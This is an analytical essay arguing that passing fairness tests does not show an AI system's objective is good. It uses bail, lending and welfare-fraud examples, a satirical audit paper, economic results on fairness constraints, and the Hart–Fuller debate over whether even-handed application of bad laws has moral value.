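# Why optimizing fairness metrics can legitimize harmful objectives in AI systems

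## Fairness metrics, objectives and what it means to legitimize a system

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people. Courts, lenders, employers and welfare offices use statistical models to help decide whom to detain, lend to, interview or investigate. Since the mid-2010s, researchers, regulators and paid auditors have tested many of these models with fairness metrics, which measure how differently a system treats two or more groups. A typical metric is the gap between the groups' error rates, and a system passes if that gap is small enough.

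People often treat passing a fairness test as most of the answer to whether an AI system should exist. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, observes that debates over whether courts and child-welfare agencies should use an algorithm depend on whether it is fair, and that rules for government algorithms often call for bias tests. But every such system also has an objective, which is what its builders made it maximize, such as profit, arrests or time spent in an app. A fairness metric doesn't measure whether that objective is worth pursuing, yet critics argue that a good score can make a harmful objective look respectable.

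### Objectives and constraints

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) uses college admissions to show how an objective gets into a model. The college has a goal, perhaps scholastic achievement, that nobody can measure directly, so it picks a target variable, a measurable stand-in for the goal. Grade point average is the obvious choice. A learning algorithm then uses the records of past students to weight each item in an application so that the resulting formula predicts that average well, and the college admits the applicants with the highest predictions. Under the older approach, staff would have argued about how much leadership or hardship should count, whereas now most of the argument, if there is one, is about the choice of target.

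Suppose the college finds that its new rule treats two groups very differently. The usual remedy is to keep the objective and add a constraint, a condition that the system must meet while it pursues the objective. In plain notation:

maximize U subject to |a − b| ≤ ε

Here U is the amount of whatever the owner wants, a and b are the rates of some outcome, such as selection or wrongful selection, in groups A and B, and ε is a tolerance that someone has to choose. Setting ε to 0 requires a and b to be equal, and setting it to 0.05 allows them to differ by up to five percentage points.

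*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gave a general method for problems of this kind. The method uses an ordinary learning algorithm as a black box to search for the classifier with the lowest error among those that keep the gap within the tolerance. Error means disagreement with a recorded label. The paper's example of a label is whether a borrower defaulted, but the mathematics would be the same if the label recorded whether the borrower could be talked into a second loan.

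Bail is a useful example because the contested part of U is explicit. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) defines U as the number of violent crimes that detention prevents, minus a cost c for each person detained, where c is between 0 and 1 and is measured in crimes prevented. With no fairness constraint, the rule that maximizes U is to detain everyone whose estimated chance of committing a violent crime exceeds c. If the court must also detain equal shares of Black and white defendants, the best rule still uses a cut-off, but a separate one for each group, for example 20 per cent for Black defendants and 10 per cent for white defendants.

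Someone who objects to pretrial detention as such would dispute U, including whether preventing a crime that a person has not committed is a reason to jail that person, and how many prevented crimes should count as much as one jailing. The court can meet the condition of equal detention rates with c at 0.1, which means jailing a great many people, or with c at 0.9, which means jailing very few. The constraint usually lowers the U that the owner can reach, and a tight enough constraint might make a bad system not worth running. But that would be a lucky side effect, and the constraint would burden a good system just as much.

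### Three fairness metrics

The rates a and b can stand for several things. Suppose a system selects people from two groups, and call a person a "right choice" if they have the property the system is meant to find. Equal selection rates (demographic or statistical parity) hold when the system selects the same share of each group. Equal error rates (equalized odds) hold when the two groups have the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate. Among people who are not right choices, the false-positive rate is the share the system selects, and among right choices, the false-negative rate is the share it misses. Predictive parity holds when the same share of those selected from each group are right choices.

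| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Right choices among them | 50 | 20 |
| People the system selects | 50 | 20 |
| Right choices it selects | 40 | 16 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |
| False-negative rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 20 = 20% |
| Right choices among the selected | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |

This system satisfies predictive parity but fails on selection rates and error rates. It fails on error rates because, among people who are not right choices, those in group A are four times as likely to be selected as those in group B.

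A system usually cannot have both equal error rates and predictive parity across groups. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that within any group FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR). Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the group's base rate (the share of its members who would be right choices), and PPV is the share of right choices among those selected. If groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ unless the system makes no wrong selections.

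The base rates in the table are 50 and 20 per cent, and the formula reproduces the false-positive rates of 20 and 5 per cent. Equalizing only one kind of error is easier. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that equal false-negative rates can coexist with predictive parity if false-positive rates differ, as in this table.

An operator therefore has some choice about which fairness test to pass. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which both groups have a cut-off of 0.50. The shares of selections that are correct are fairly similar (73.1 per cent for group A, 68.5 for B), but the false-positive rates are very different (26.7 per cent for A, 9.3 for B). Lowering group B's cut-off to 0.30 raises its false-positive rate and lowers its false-negative rate to about 27 per cent each, which roughly matches group A's error rates without making anyone in group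 A better off. Chouldechova's formula implies that only about 54 per cent of selections from group B are then correct. Which metric deserves priority depends on the decision. The same text suggests equal false-negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false-positive rates for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if two groups' data differ at all, a system that satisfies every criterion on a finite checklist still violates some other criterion. This is perhaps less damaging to auditors than it sounds, because a "criterion" in the proof can compare almost any function of the data, so the violated one may concern a morally irrelevant difference. But even an infinite checklist would only compare the groups with each other.

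The table doesn't show what makes a choice correct. The 50 people in group A might be patients with an early tumour that a scan would catch, or borrowers who will fall behind and pay late fees for years. The percentages would be the same, but the errors would mean different things. In the lending case, a false negative is a person the lender failed to exploit, and equal false-negative rates mean that it misses the same share of exploitable borrowers in both groups.

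### The same shape in language models

Developers of language models use constraints too. A harmlessness filter uses training or a separate classifier to make a model refuse or alter outputs judged harmful. In *Safe RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) formulated the training version as maximizing the expected helpfulness of the model's replies while keeping the harm score of every reply within a limit. Guaranteeing this for every possible reply is hard, so they limited the average score instead. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the method with this limit on the average, set by a chosen threshold that plays the same role as ε in the fairness problem.

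Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, contains a short list of things Claude must never do, such as give serious help to people who want to build weapons of mass casualty. It calls these prohibitions "boundaries or filters on the space of acceptable actions", not broader goals for Claude to promote. Anthropic places more hope in the model's wider judgment than in this list.

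A fairness metric compares groups over many decisions, whereas a filter checks single outputs. Dai and colleagues, for example, had crowdworkers label each question-and-answer pair separately. A filter is stricter in one respect, because it limits the amount of harm rather than the difference in harm between groups. But it is also easier to get around, even without trickery. If an app's objective is to keep lonely people talking for as long as possible, the damage may build up over thousands of replies, none of which comes near the limit.

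### Two senses of legitimacy

When critics say that a test "legitimizes" a system, they could mean that it makes the system morally entitled to make its decisions (normative legitimacy) or that it leads people to believe the system is entitled to make them (perceived legitimacy). In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) call the perceived kind "descriptive" and trace it to the sociologist Max Weber, who thought every system of authority rests on belief. The two kinds often go together, but Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect worse mismatches with automated systems because people stop re-examining what they deal with every day, statistics give an impression of objectivity, and how the systems work is often a trade secret.

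Much of the literature switches between the two senses of legitimacy. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan first explain that institutions need legitimacy because people have to believe in them, then define their subject as whether it is morally justifiable to automate a decision at all. They warn that arguing over fair shares inside a fundamentally unjust institution achieves nothing at best, and "at worst helps prop up the institution's legitimacy". They must mean perceived legitimacy here, since such an institution has no real entitlement to prop up. For the critics' argument, legitimizing a system therefore means raising its perceived legitimacy, whether or not the system deserves it.

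Whether someone has the right to run a system is also a separate question from whether the system serves a good end. An elected council may have the authority to run a policing programme and still run it for a bad end, and a software vendor may pursue a good end with no authority to decide anything. Stone and Mittelstadt borrow three questions about power from the philosopher Seth Lazar: whether the right person holds it, whether that person exercises it in the right way, and whether it serves the right ends. Fairness metrics help answer part of the second question. Not every new model raises new questions about authority. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that many lenders and employers already hold their powers legitimately under existing law, and their concern is with new or changed powers.

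### Three claims in one thesis

The thesis that fairness metrics legitimize harmful objectives contains a claim about logic, a claim about what people come to believe, and a claim about blame.

The logical claim is that passing a fairness test does not show that a system's objective is good. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a ride-hailing firm that makes sure drivers of every group are equally likely to find riders and earn similar wages, while its matching algorithm keeps all their wages low. A lender could likewise spread subprime loans evenly. The constraint then ensures only that people are "equally subject to its effects". *POTs* (2018), a longer paper by the same researchers, calls fairness claims about a system that is unjust by design "meaningless". That seems too strong. The claim that all the drivers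 now earn equally little may be true, and it may matter a good deal to those who used to earn even less, but it doesn't settle whether the firm should be suppressing wages. Failing a fairness test doesn't show that the objective is bad, either. A cancer screen that works badly for one group fails its test, but its objective is still good.

Whether people accept a system more readily because it has passed a fairness test is an empirical question, and the answer could be no even though the logical claim is true. Green writes that algorithms meeting fairness standards often "legitimize unjust institutions". Weinberg (2022), in *Rethinking Fairness*, surveyed 58 critical works and lists the use of fairness measures to avoid regulation among nine recurring themes. This shows how widely scholars hold the worry, but it isn't evidence that they are right. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic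 Fairness Is a Category Error?*, more cautiously notes that vendors of hiring software appeared to get good publicity from bias audits while avoiding scrutiny of whether their products worked. But the broader idea that small improvements forestall deeper reform, Narayanan writes, "is hard to test empirically".

The moral claim is that those who supply the test share the blame for what the system does. Stone and Mittelstadt come close to it when they write that discussing fairness before legitimacy is "a tacit endorsement of a decision-maker's power". But endorsing a power does not amount to complicity, which means sharing the blame for a wrong that someone else commits. An engineer who reduces a model's errors may also leave fewer people wrongly in jail. The moral claim probably depends a good deal on the empirical one. If an audit changes nobody's mind and does not prolong the system's use,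 it is hard to say what the auditor contributed to the harm, although some moral views condemn taking part regardless of its effects.

Much of this debate's force comes from examples with objectives that nearly everyone rejects, such as an academic satire about a debiased algorithm that picks elderly people to be rendered into slurry. People can object to that without a theory of legitimacy, but most real disputes concern objectives on which informed people disagree. A standard example is jailing people for predicted crimes. Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS, a risk score in American courts, would have been just if journalists had found no racial disparity in it. Without taking a side, Narayanan presents the objections that detaining people based on a forecast fails to respect them as responsible agents, and that it moves criminal justice away from rehabilitation and towards incapacitation.

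The logical claim applies to such cases too, because it does not assume that the objective is bad. A firm supporter of preventive detention can agree that equal false-positive rates are no argument for jailing people on a forecast. The empirical claim also applies, though the complaint is slightly different. If a test leads people to think it has settled a dispute it did not address, they are misled whichever side is right. Blame is harder to assign, because an auditor cannot share in a wrong if there is none. Someone who is unsure about preventive detention therefore has to decide whether to help without knowing whether it is wrong.

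## How a system can pass a fairness test and still do harm

Because informed people disagree about preventive detention, that example doesn't clearly show how much a fairness test leaves out. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), the slurry satire mentioned earlier, uses an objective that nobody defends. It is written as an ordinary research paper in which three researchers audit an algorithm for Logan-Nolan Industries, an invented company that renders old people into slurry and sells it as food. Volunteers have run short, so the company searches social media and phone records for people with few social ties, uses computer vision to pick out those who look over 60, and sends drones to collect them.

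The researchers test the algorithm on 900 photographs of employees and their relatives, sorted into 30 groups by race and gender. It selects 44.6 per cent of white cisgender men and 0.7 per cent of non-binary Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. The researchers call this "clearly unacceptable". In response, the company's engineers collect data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, trans people and people of colour, and add it to the model.

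| Share selected for slurry | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the 30 cells | 0.7% | 41.2% |
| Highest of the 30 cells | 44.6% | 56.9% |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 43.9 points | 15.7 points |
| White cisgender men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| Mean of the 30 cells | 9.0% | 49.6% |

Keyes and colleagues print only the individual cells, so the means here are plain averages that ignore how many people each cell contains. The fix worked as a fairness exercise, since it shrank the gap by almost two thirds, but it did so entirely by killing more people. White cisgender men, whose treatment prompted the complaint, are exactly as likely to be turned into slurry as before. The rates in the other 29 cells all rose, and the average rate is now more than five times as high.

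The engineers' remedy is realistic, because models often do worse on groups that are scarce in their training data, and developers often respond by collecting more data on those groups. If the model detects tumours, this helps the patients it used to miss. In the satire, it harms the people the model used to miss. *POTs* points out that the remedy can have a drawback even in a well-meant system, because the developer has to gather more personal data from more people.

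The researchers in the satire say they will check whether false positives and false negatives fall evenly on all groups, but their tables give only the share of each group that the algorithm selects. To work out error rates, they would have needed a list of the people the company was right to kill, so the omission is probably a joke.

The audit also covers accountability and transparency, two other standards that researchers commonly set for algorithms. The drone now gives each person ten seconds to object and lists the variables behind the decision, such as how many birthday cards the person received. Relatives get the serial numbers of the food products and 30 days to appeal. So adding more tests doesn't necessarily help if none of them covers the objective. The researchers imagine a critic who says the real trouble is that "they're making people into sausage", and who complains that the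 researchers have treated a moral problem as a fault of implementation.

A satire with made-up numbers can show that a system may become fairer and more harmful at once, but not how often this happens. The engineers could instead have closed the gap by lowering the rate for white men to 0.7 per cent.

### The gap and the level

The gap is the difference in harm between groups, and the level is the total amount of harm. In an invented example, a welfare office uses a model to look for fraud, as offices in Amsterdam and Britain have done. The model screens 10,000 honest claimants from each of two groups and wrongly flags 8 per cent of group A and 4 per cent of group B for fraud.

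| | Honest claimants | Accused in A | Accused in B | Gap | Falsely accused in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20,000 | 8% | 4% | 4 points | 1,200 |
| Both groups at 8% | 20,000 | 8% | 8% | 0 | 1,600 |
| Both groups at 4% | 20,000 | 4% | 4% | 0 | 800 |
| Both at 4%, larger programme | 60,000 | 4% | 4% | 0 | 2,400 |

The office can close the gap by lowering the cut-off for group B, so that the model accuses more of its members, or by raising the cut-off for group A. Either way the system passes with a perfect score, but the first option produces twice as many false accusations as the second. Setting both groups' rates at 6 per cent would leave the total at 1,200. The office could also build a model that makes fewer mistakes about everyone, but the test doesn't require it.

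The office's objective determines whether it raises group A's cut-off or lowers group B's. Raising group A's cut-off means missing some real fraud in that group. Lowering group B's catches more fraud, and the only drawback for the office is having to handle extra false accusations. An office that cares mostly about the money it recovers will tend to lower group B's cut-off, while one that cares a lot about not accusing honest people will raise group A's. The weight the objective gives to false accusations is what a critic would most want to examine, and it also decides whether the fairness fix does good or harm.

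The last row assumes that the office takes the better of the two options and, after passing the test, extends the model to three times as many people. The error rate is half what group A used to face, but the number of false accusations has doubled. Any expansion beyond 30,000 honest claimants would wipe out the reduction in false accusations. Whether passing a test does lead offices to expand is an empirical question.

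Tests based on ratios also don't account for how many people a model harms. A model that falsely accused 0.8 per cent of group A and 0.4 per cent of group B would harm 120 people, a tenth of the original number. Judged by the ratio of the two rates, it would be as unfair as the original and less fair than the version that harms 1,600.

The level of false accusations is not a complete measure of harm. A larger programme also catches more fraud, and someone who thinks the programme worthwhile might accept 2,400 false accusations. Whether they are right depends on what the programme achieves and the harm it does, and a gap of zero between groups doesn't help to settle that.

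### When the owner's best rule is already fair

In both examples, somebody changes the system to pass the test. *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020) describes conditions under which the owner passes just by pursuing the objective as well as possible.

In their model an owner makes a yes-or-no decision about each person. W is 1 if the owner selects the person and 0 otherwise. M is the person's "merit", which here means only the thing that the owner wants from people, such as a worker's output. The cost of selecting one person, such as a wage, is c. The owner maximizes

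E[W(M − c)]

where E is the average over everyone about whom the owner decides. A person whom the owner turns down adds nothing to this average, and a person whom the owner selects adds M minus c. The bail objective that Corbett-Davies and colleagues used has this form, with M equal to 1 for a defendant who would commit a violent crime.

Now suppose that M is either 0 or 1, that the owner can predict it perfectly, and that no constraint applies. Suppose also that c lies between 0 and 1, since otherwise the owner would select everybody or nobody. Selecting a person whose M is 1 gains the owner 1 − c, and selecting a person whose M is 0 loses c. The best rule is therefore to select everyone whose M is 1 and nobody else. The average M of those selected is then 1 in both groups, so the rule satisfies predictive parity, which requires that average to be equal across groups.

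The same rule also gives both groups equal error rates, because it makes no errors. Chouldechova's conflict between the two kinds of metric disappears, because her formula does not imply it for a system that makes no wrong selections. The proof holds whatever M measures, so a predatory lender who selected every exploitable borrower and nobody else would score perfectly on both tests.

Kasy and Abebe also give an example in which a system becomes fair by this standard but leaves the people subject to it worse off. To put numbers on it, suppose an employer can see only which group each applicant belongs to. In group A 80 per cent of applicants would be productive, in group B 60 per cent, and the cost c is 0.5. Both averages exceed the cost, so the employer hires everyone. This violates predictive parity, because 80 per cent of those hired from group A are productive but only 60 per cent of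 those from group B. Then a better model lets the employer identify the productive applicants and hire only them. Predictive parity now holds exactly, but a fifth of group A and two fifths of group B have lost their jobs, and no applicant has gained one. Someone who thinks that jobs should go only to productive workers may approve of the change, but passing the test is not evidence for that view.

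Perfect prediction is a demanding condition, which Kasy (2024) weakens in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*. The paper proves that when an owner's profit is close to the best possible, the groups' error rates must be close to equal and predictive parity must nearly hold. Suppose two groups are the same size, 50 per cent of people in the first and 20 per cent in the second have an M of 1, and c is 0.5. If the system decides wrongly about 1 per cent of people, Kasy's bound allows the groups' false-negative rates to differ by up to 14 percentage points. They could actually differ by 10 points, if every error were a person missed in the second group. Once the system is wrong about 8 per cent of people, the bound is above 100 points and no longer limits the difference.

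Most systems that forecast human behaviour are wrong much more often than that. More than a third of the defendants whom the COMPAS risk score rated as medium or high risk did not reoffend within two years. At that level of accuracy, fairness constraints do make a system serve its owner's objective less well, and a court or employer can't count on its system passing a fairness test by default. Kasy argues that definitions of fairness put the interests of owners in place of those of disadvantaged groups, and calls this an "ideological sleight of hand". That seems too strong for systems as inaccurate as COMPAS. But because a harmful objective can go together with perfect fairness scores in the most favourable case for the owner, nobody can infer from the scores that the objective is harmless.

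Kasy and Abebe used the COMPAS data to estimate how jail time would change as predictive parity improved. They compared the actual scores with two hypothetical sets. In the first, they lowered every Black defendant's score by one point and raised every white defendant's by one. In the second, they gave the maximum score to everyone who later reoffended and the minimum to everyone else.

| Scores | Reoffended, among Black defendants rated medium or high | Reoffended, among white defendants rated medium or high | Mean days in jail, all defendants | Black mean minus white mean |
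|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% | 55% | 44.2 | 12.2 days |
| Actual | 64% | 60% | 43.6 | 23.5 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100% | 100% | 56.7 | 23.0 days |

Predictive parity improves from each row to the next. Kasy and Abebe conclude that inequality also grows, both between and within racial groups. This is only half right for the difference between groups, which nearly doubles in the first step and then stays about the same. In the second step, to perfect prediction, the average defendant's time in jail would rise by 30 per cent, although the share of defendants with a medium or high rating barely changes.

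These are rough estimates. They assume that, among defendants with the same recorded features, the score was effectively random, which Kasy and Abebe describe as a strong assumption. Some of the extra jail time may also come from how they built the last scenario, where every score is either 1 or 10. Still, the estimates suggest that a fairer score can lead to more jail time.

The result does not apply to one common metric, equal selection rates. This metric does not depend on M, so an owner who predicts perfectly can still fail it. The employer who hires only productive people, for instance, hires 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other. Requiring equal selection rates would constrain even this employer, which might be a reason to prefer the metric when the owner's goal is suspect. But like the other metrics, it does not limit how many people are selected overall. A court can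 satisfy it by jailing 5 per cent of each group or half of each. The figures in the slurry satire are also selection rates. Kasy adds that equal selection does not ensure equal welfare, because a group that starts out poorer remains poorer when both groups are hired at the same rate.

### When a stricter constraint leaves both groups worse off

The problems described so far come from the system owner's goals. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, found that a fairness constraint can also backfire in a system that distributes a benefit.

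Hu and Chen studied a support vector machine, a standard method that gives each person a score and approves those who score above zero. Whoever trains the model wants its decisions to match the recorded labels as closely as possible. A fairness constraint limits the covariance between people's scores and their group membership to a tolerance ε, which in effect limits the difference between the groups' average scores. Researchers use this stand-in because constraining the decisions themselves makes the best model much harder to compute. Hu and Chen measure a group's welfare by the share of its members whom the model approves, assuming that people want to be approved, as they would for a loan.

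Hu and Chen then gradually tightened ε and tracked the decision for each person. Over some ranges of ε, the scores shift and the learner's result gets worse, but every decision stays the same, so the model meets a stricter fairness standard without making any applicant better off. At certain values, someone's decision switches between approval and rejection, and Hu and Chen worked out when such a switch removes an approval without adding another. A tighter constraint can thus leave both groups with fewer approvals and the learner with a less accurate model. Always preferring the model with the smaller ε therefore violates the Pareto principle, a basic rule of welfare economics that forbids choosing an option that is worse for everyone. On the Adult dataset, a collection of American census records often used for such tests, the approval rates of women and men rise and fall irregularly as ε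 shrinks, and some stricter models are worse for both groups and the learner than looser ones.

This result is possible because the constraint applies to average scores, while the people being scored care about approvals. Four people with scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3 have an average of zero, and the model approves three of them. Four people with scores of 3, −1, −1 and −1 also have an average of zero, but the model approves only one. The two groups being compared could both go from the first pattern to the second without changing the measured gap between them.

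If a bank had to equalize the approval rates themselves, it would normally choose a rate between the two it would have set freely, and one group would gain. So the case in which everybody loses probably depends a lot on using a stand-in for equal approval rates. Hu and Chen reply, in effect, that practitioners use stand-ins, and they argue that their analysis covers many besides the one they tested.

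*Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) models a regulator who imposes a fairness constraint on a bank without knowing exactly what a loan is worth to each borrower. If the regulator's estimates are far enough off, the constraint can hurt the group it was supposed to help. But the paper proves that the constraint helps that group whenever the estimates correctly show which group is worse off, and a regulator might often know that much.

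This guarantee may be less useful against a predatory lender. The basic model assumes that a loan is on average worth having, because rational people wouldn't apply otherwise. Ben-Porat and colleagues say they can relax this assumption, but a dispute about predatory loans is about whether it holds. Hu and Chen's result also means something different when being selected is harmful. If their model chose people for detention, a tighter fairness constraint that reduced selection in both groups would send fewer people to jail.

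### Objectives that are antisocial by design

Neither Hu and Chen's learner nor Ben-Porat's regulator intends harm. Overdorf and colleagues object that fairness research usually assumes the owner of a system means well too. They argue that researchers tend to treat harm as an accident that happens because a developer chose the wrong objective by mistake or had too little good data. The natural remedy is then a better tool, which the developer will be glad to use. But the developer may have chosen the objective on purpose, because it is profitable to produce an outcome that is bad for other people. Overdorf and colleagues call such objectives "asocial". An owner with an asocial objective has little reason to apply fairness methods honestly, and applying them would not replace the objective.

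Comparing groups of users would miss some of the harm in their examples. Waze, a navigation app, sends drivers through residential streets that are unsuited to heavy traffic. Even if it gave drivers of every race equally good routes, the traffic would still affect residents, who may not use the app and so would not be counted in the comparison. *POTs* adds a surveillance system that recognizes faces of every skin colour equally well. A test would count the people harmed by this system, but it would show no gap because they all lose privacy equally. *POTs* also describes a policing system that spreads officers evenly over neighbourhoods. If encounters with the police are more dangerous for minorities, the same number of patrols will harm them more.

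*POTs* also considers the most favourable case, in which the owner wants to benefit society and knows exactly how. The owner discards every setting of the system that could be improved for the owner or for society without making the other worse off, then picks the remaining setting with the greatest social benefit. Even this owner can do harm if the system's goal makes every available setting harmful. This is nearly a truism, but it shows that the problem lies in which settings are available. Switching the system off is usually not one of them, so even careful tuning won't lead the owner to consider it.

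This argument is weakest in its evidence about intentions. Overdorf and colleagues name Uber in their ride-hailing example but do not try to prove that it holds wages down, and several of their other cases are hypothetical. A profit motive also isn't antisocial in itself, since it gives Waze a reason to find people quick routes. An auditor who suspects a harmful objective would need evidence about the particular system. There is also the problem of who should choose the objective.

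The criticism of fairness methods holds even if most owners are honest. If a test gives the same result for a well-meaning owner and a malicious one, an auditor can't use it to tell them apart.

### Did anyone claim that passing was enough?

A fairness researcher might object that much of this criticism is unfair, because nobody ever said that a good score proves a system just. The standard textbook supports this objection. In the preface to *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) warn that no statistical criterion is enough to support a conclusive claim of fairness, that the criteria are not suitable targets for optimization, and that satisfying one of them "permits blatantly unfair solutions".

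Barocas and colleagues treat fairness metrics as diagnostic tools, much as a doctor treats a temperature reading. A difference in error rates prompts people to ask whom the system's mistakes harm, and it may give the system's owner a reason to collect better data. If people can't agree on an acceptable target variable, Barocas and colleagues think it may be right to stop using machine learning for that decision, a conclusion that nobody would reach by adding constraints to the model. On this view, the satire attacks a misuse of fairness metrics, and the mathematical results describe what happens when people don't use the metrics as diagnostic tools.

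This is a convincing defence of the textbook but a weaker one of the field as a whole, where researchers have put a great deal of effort into using the metrics as constraints. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* (2022), whose title refers to the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it, describes methods for every stage of building a model. Developers can alter the training data, add a constraint to the learning process, as Agarwal and colleagues do, or adjust the finished model's predictions. The paper also finds that there is still little guidance on which technique suits which context. Careful writers rarely claim that passing a fairness test is enough, but many people in the public debates that Green describes act as though it were.

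A fairness test sometimes does expose a bad target. Kasy cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that American health care providers used to decide which patients should get extra help. It gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients who were equally ill. This gap revealed a flaw in the algorithm's target. Its builders had used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed, but cost also depends on income and insurance.

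Obermeyer and colleagues could use a fairness test to find fault with the algorithm's target because they had their own view of what the system was for, and so compared the scores with how ill the patients were. If they had accepted the builders' target and checked only how well the scores predicted costs, the algorithm might have looked fair.

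## What fair treatment is worth when the purpose is wrong

An auditor who judges a system's purpose independently, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, may conclude that the purpose is wrong even though the error rates are the same for every group. Whether the equal rates are then worth anything is a moral question. Legal philosophers have argued since the 1950s about a similar question, whether it matters that officials apply a wicked law evenly.

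In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) distinguished administering a law justly from the law itself being just. Law consists of general rules, and applying a general rule means treating alike the cases that the rule counts as alike. Hart thought this gave every legal system some contact with morality. But officials could still apply "hideously oppressive" laws with "the most pedantic impartiality", and could leave a whole population of slaves without protection from violence and theft.

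Even this small connection between consistency and justice is open to doubt. Suppose an official whose job is to return escaped slaves to their owners sends back nine and lets the tenth go. The official has treated like cases differently, but it is hard to see how releasing the tenth person wrongs the other nine, who were wronged by being returned. The philosopher David Lyons criticized Hart's idea of formal justice in 1973, and Gardner (2010), in *Hart on Legality, Justice, and Morality*, notes that Hart later conceded his claim needed considerable modification.

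Fairness metrics don't guarantee that a system treats like cases alike, either. In the bail example, equal detention rates required a higher cut-off for Black defendants than for white ones, so when a white and a Black defendant each have an estimated risk of 15 per cent, the court jails the white defendant and releases the Black one. This may be justified, for instance if the estimates are biased. But someone who values Hart's kind of impartiality can't assume that a fairness metric measures it.

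### Fuller's inner morality and the craft of poisoning

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, thought that Hart had undervalued the discipline of keeping to rules. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he imagines a selfish absolute monarch who promises to reward obedience and punish disobedience, but never checks who obeyed, and so regularly punishes the loyal and rewards the disloyal. The monarch then corrects this, but starts to mumble orders so badly that nobody can follow them. Fuller argues that even a selfish ruler needs some self-restraint to create anything that deserves to be called law. He called these restraints the "internal morality of law". In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he listed eight: rules should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent with one another, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials should follow them.

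Hart replied that people could call this a morality if they liked, but that it was "compatible with very great iniquity". In a 1965 review of Fuller's book, he compared it with the craft of poisoning. A poisoner also has principles, such as avoiding poisons that make the victim vomit or whose colour or shape attracts notice. These principles make poisoning more effective, but it would be odd to call them the morality of poisoning. Hart was distinguishing efficiency in pursuing a purpose from moral judgement about the purpose.

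This answers the example of the monarch well, because Fuller argued there from the ruler's own interests, but it is a weaker account of what legality does for everyone else. A poisoner's principles do nothing for the victim, whereas people living under clear, public laws can see what the state will punish and avoid doing it. Hart agreed. As Gardner shows, Hart's writings on punishment treat legality as a protection for individual freedom, even where the law is otherwise immoral. In *Positivism and Legality*, Waldron (2008) argues that Hart never gave Fuller a clear answer, sometimes suggesting that legality has moral significance and elsewhere scorning the idea.

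One of Fuller's own cases shows how much this protection can be worth. In 1944 a German soldier on a short visit home privately criticized Hitler to his wife. She wanted to be rid of him, so she reported him. A military court sentenced him to death, though the army sent him back to the front instead. One of the statutes at issue, passed in 1938, prescribed death only for people who undermined the war effort publicly, a limit Nazi courts generally ignored. If the court had followed the wording of this bad law, it would probably not have sentenced him to death.

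Fuller used such cases to argue that rulers with evil aims rarely keep to the inner morality of law. After the purge of June 1934, in which the Nazis killed more than seventy members of their own party, Hitler had his cabinet pass a law that retroactively legalised the killings. Rumours of secret laws circulated repeatedly, and when legal forms became inconvenient, the party acted in the streets instead. Fuller also thought that people who have to explain and justify their decisions will generally make better ones, and that coherence has more affinity with goodness than with evil.

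Fuller admitted that this belief might seem naive, and it does seem to claim too much. Nazi Germany is only one regime, and apartheid South Africa put much of its racial policy into published statutes that ordinary courts applied, although it also detained opponents without trial. A ruler who wants to control millions of people for decades may find clear rules very useful.

Even if Fuller was right about law, his argument would do little to support fairness metrics. Legality protects people because they can learn the rules and act on them. Someone who learns that a fraud model falsely accuses 4 per cent of honest claimants in every group can't use this to avoid a false accusation. An office could achieve those equal error rates with secret variables that it changes every month. Fuller's reasoning better supports publishing a system's rules and letting people contest its decisions, which are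 separate safeguards from equal error rates.

### A sharp knife

In the 1970s the philosopher Joseph Raz compared compliance with the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, a comparison that has become standard. As Double Aspect's *Lost Virtue* (2018) summarizes it, both can serve bad ends as well as good ones. Sharpness makes a knife better as a knife but doesn't indicate what its owner will cut.

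Some fairness scores come close to measuring only how well a system does its job, whatever the job is. Kasy showed that when an owner's profit is close to the best possible, error rates are nearly equal across groups. This is less true of constraints that make the owner give something up, as when a court detains equal shares of two groups, because those constraints also restrain the owner.

Raz also described the rule of law as "essentially a negative value". According to Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, he saw it as a way to minimize dangers that the law itself creates. It seems useful to think about fairness in algorithms the same way. A fraud model can't discriminate against anyone until a welfare office uses it, so engineers who remove a racial gap from its errors prevent a harm that the model would have introduced. That is worth doing, but it doesn't offset the model's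 other harms, just as using clean instruments doesn't help justify an unnecessary operation.

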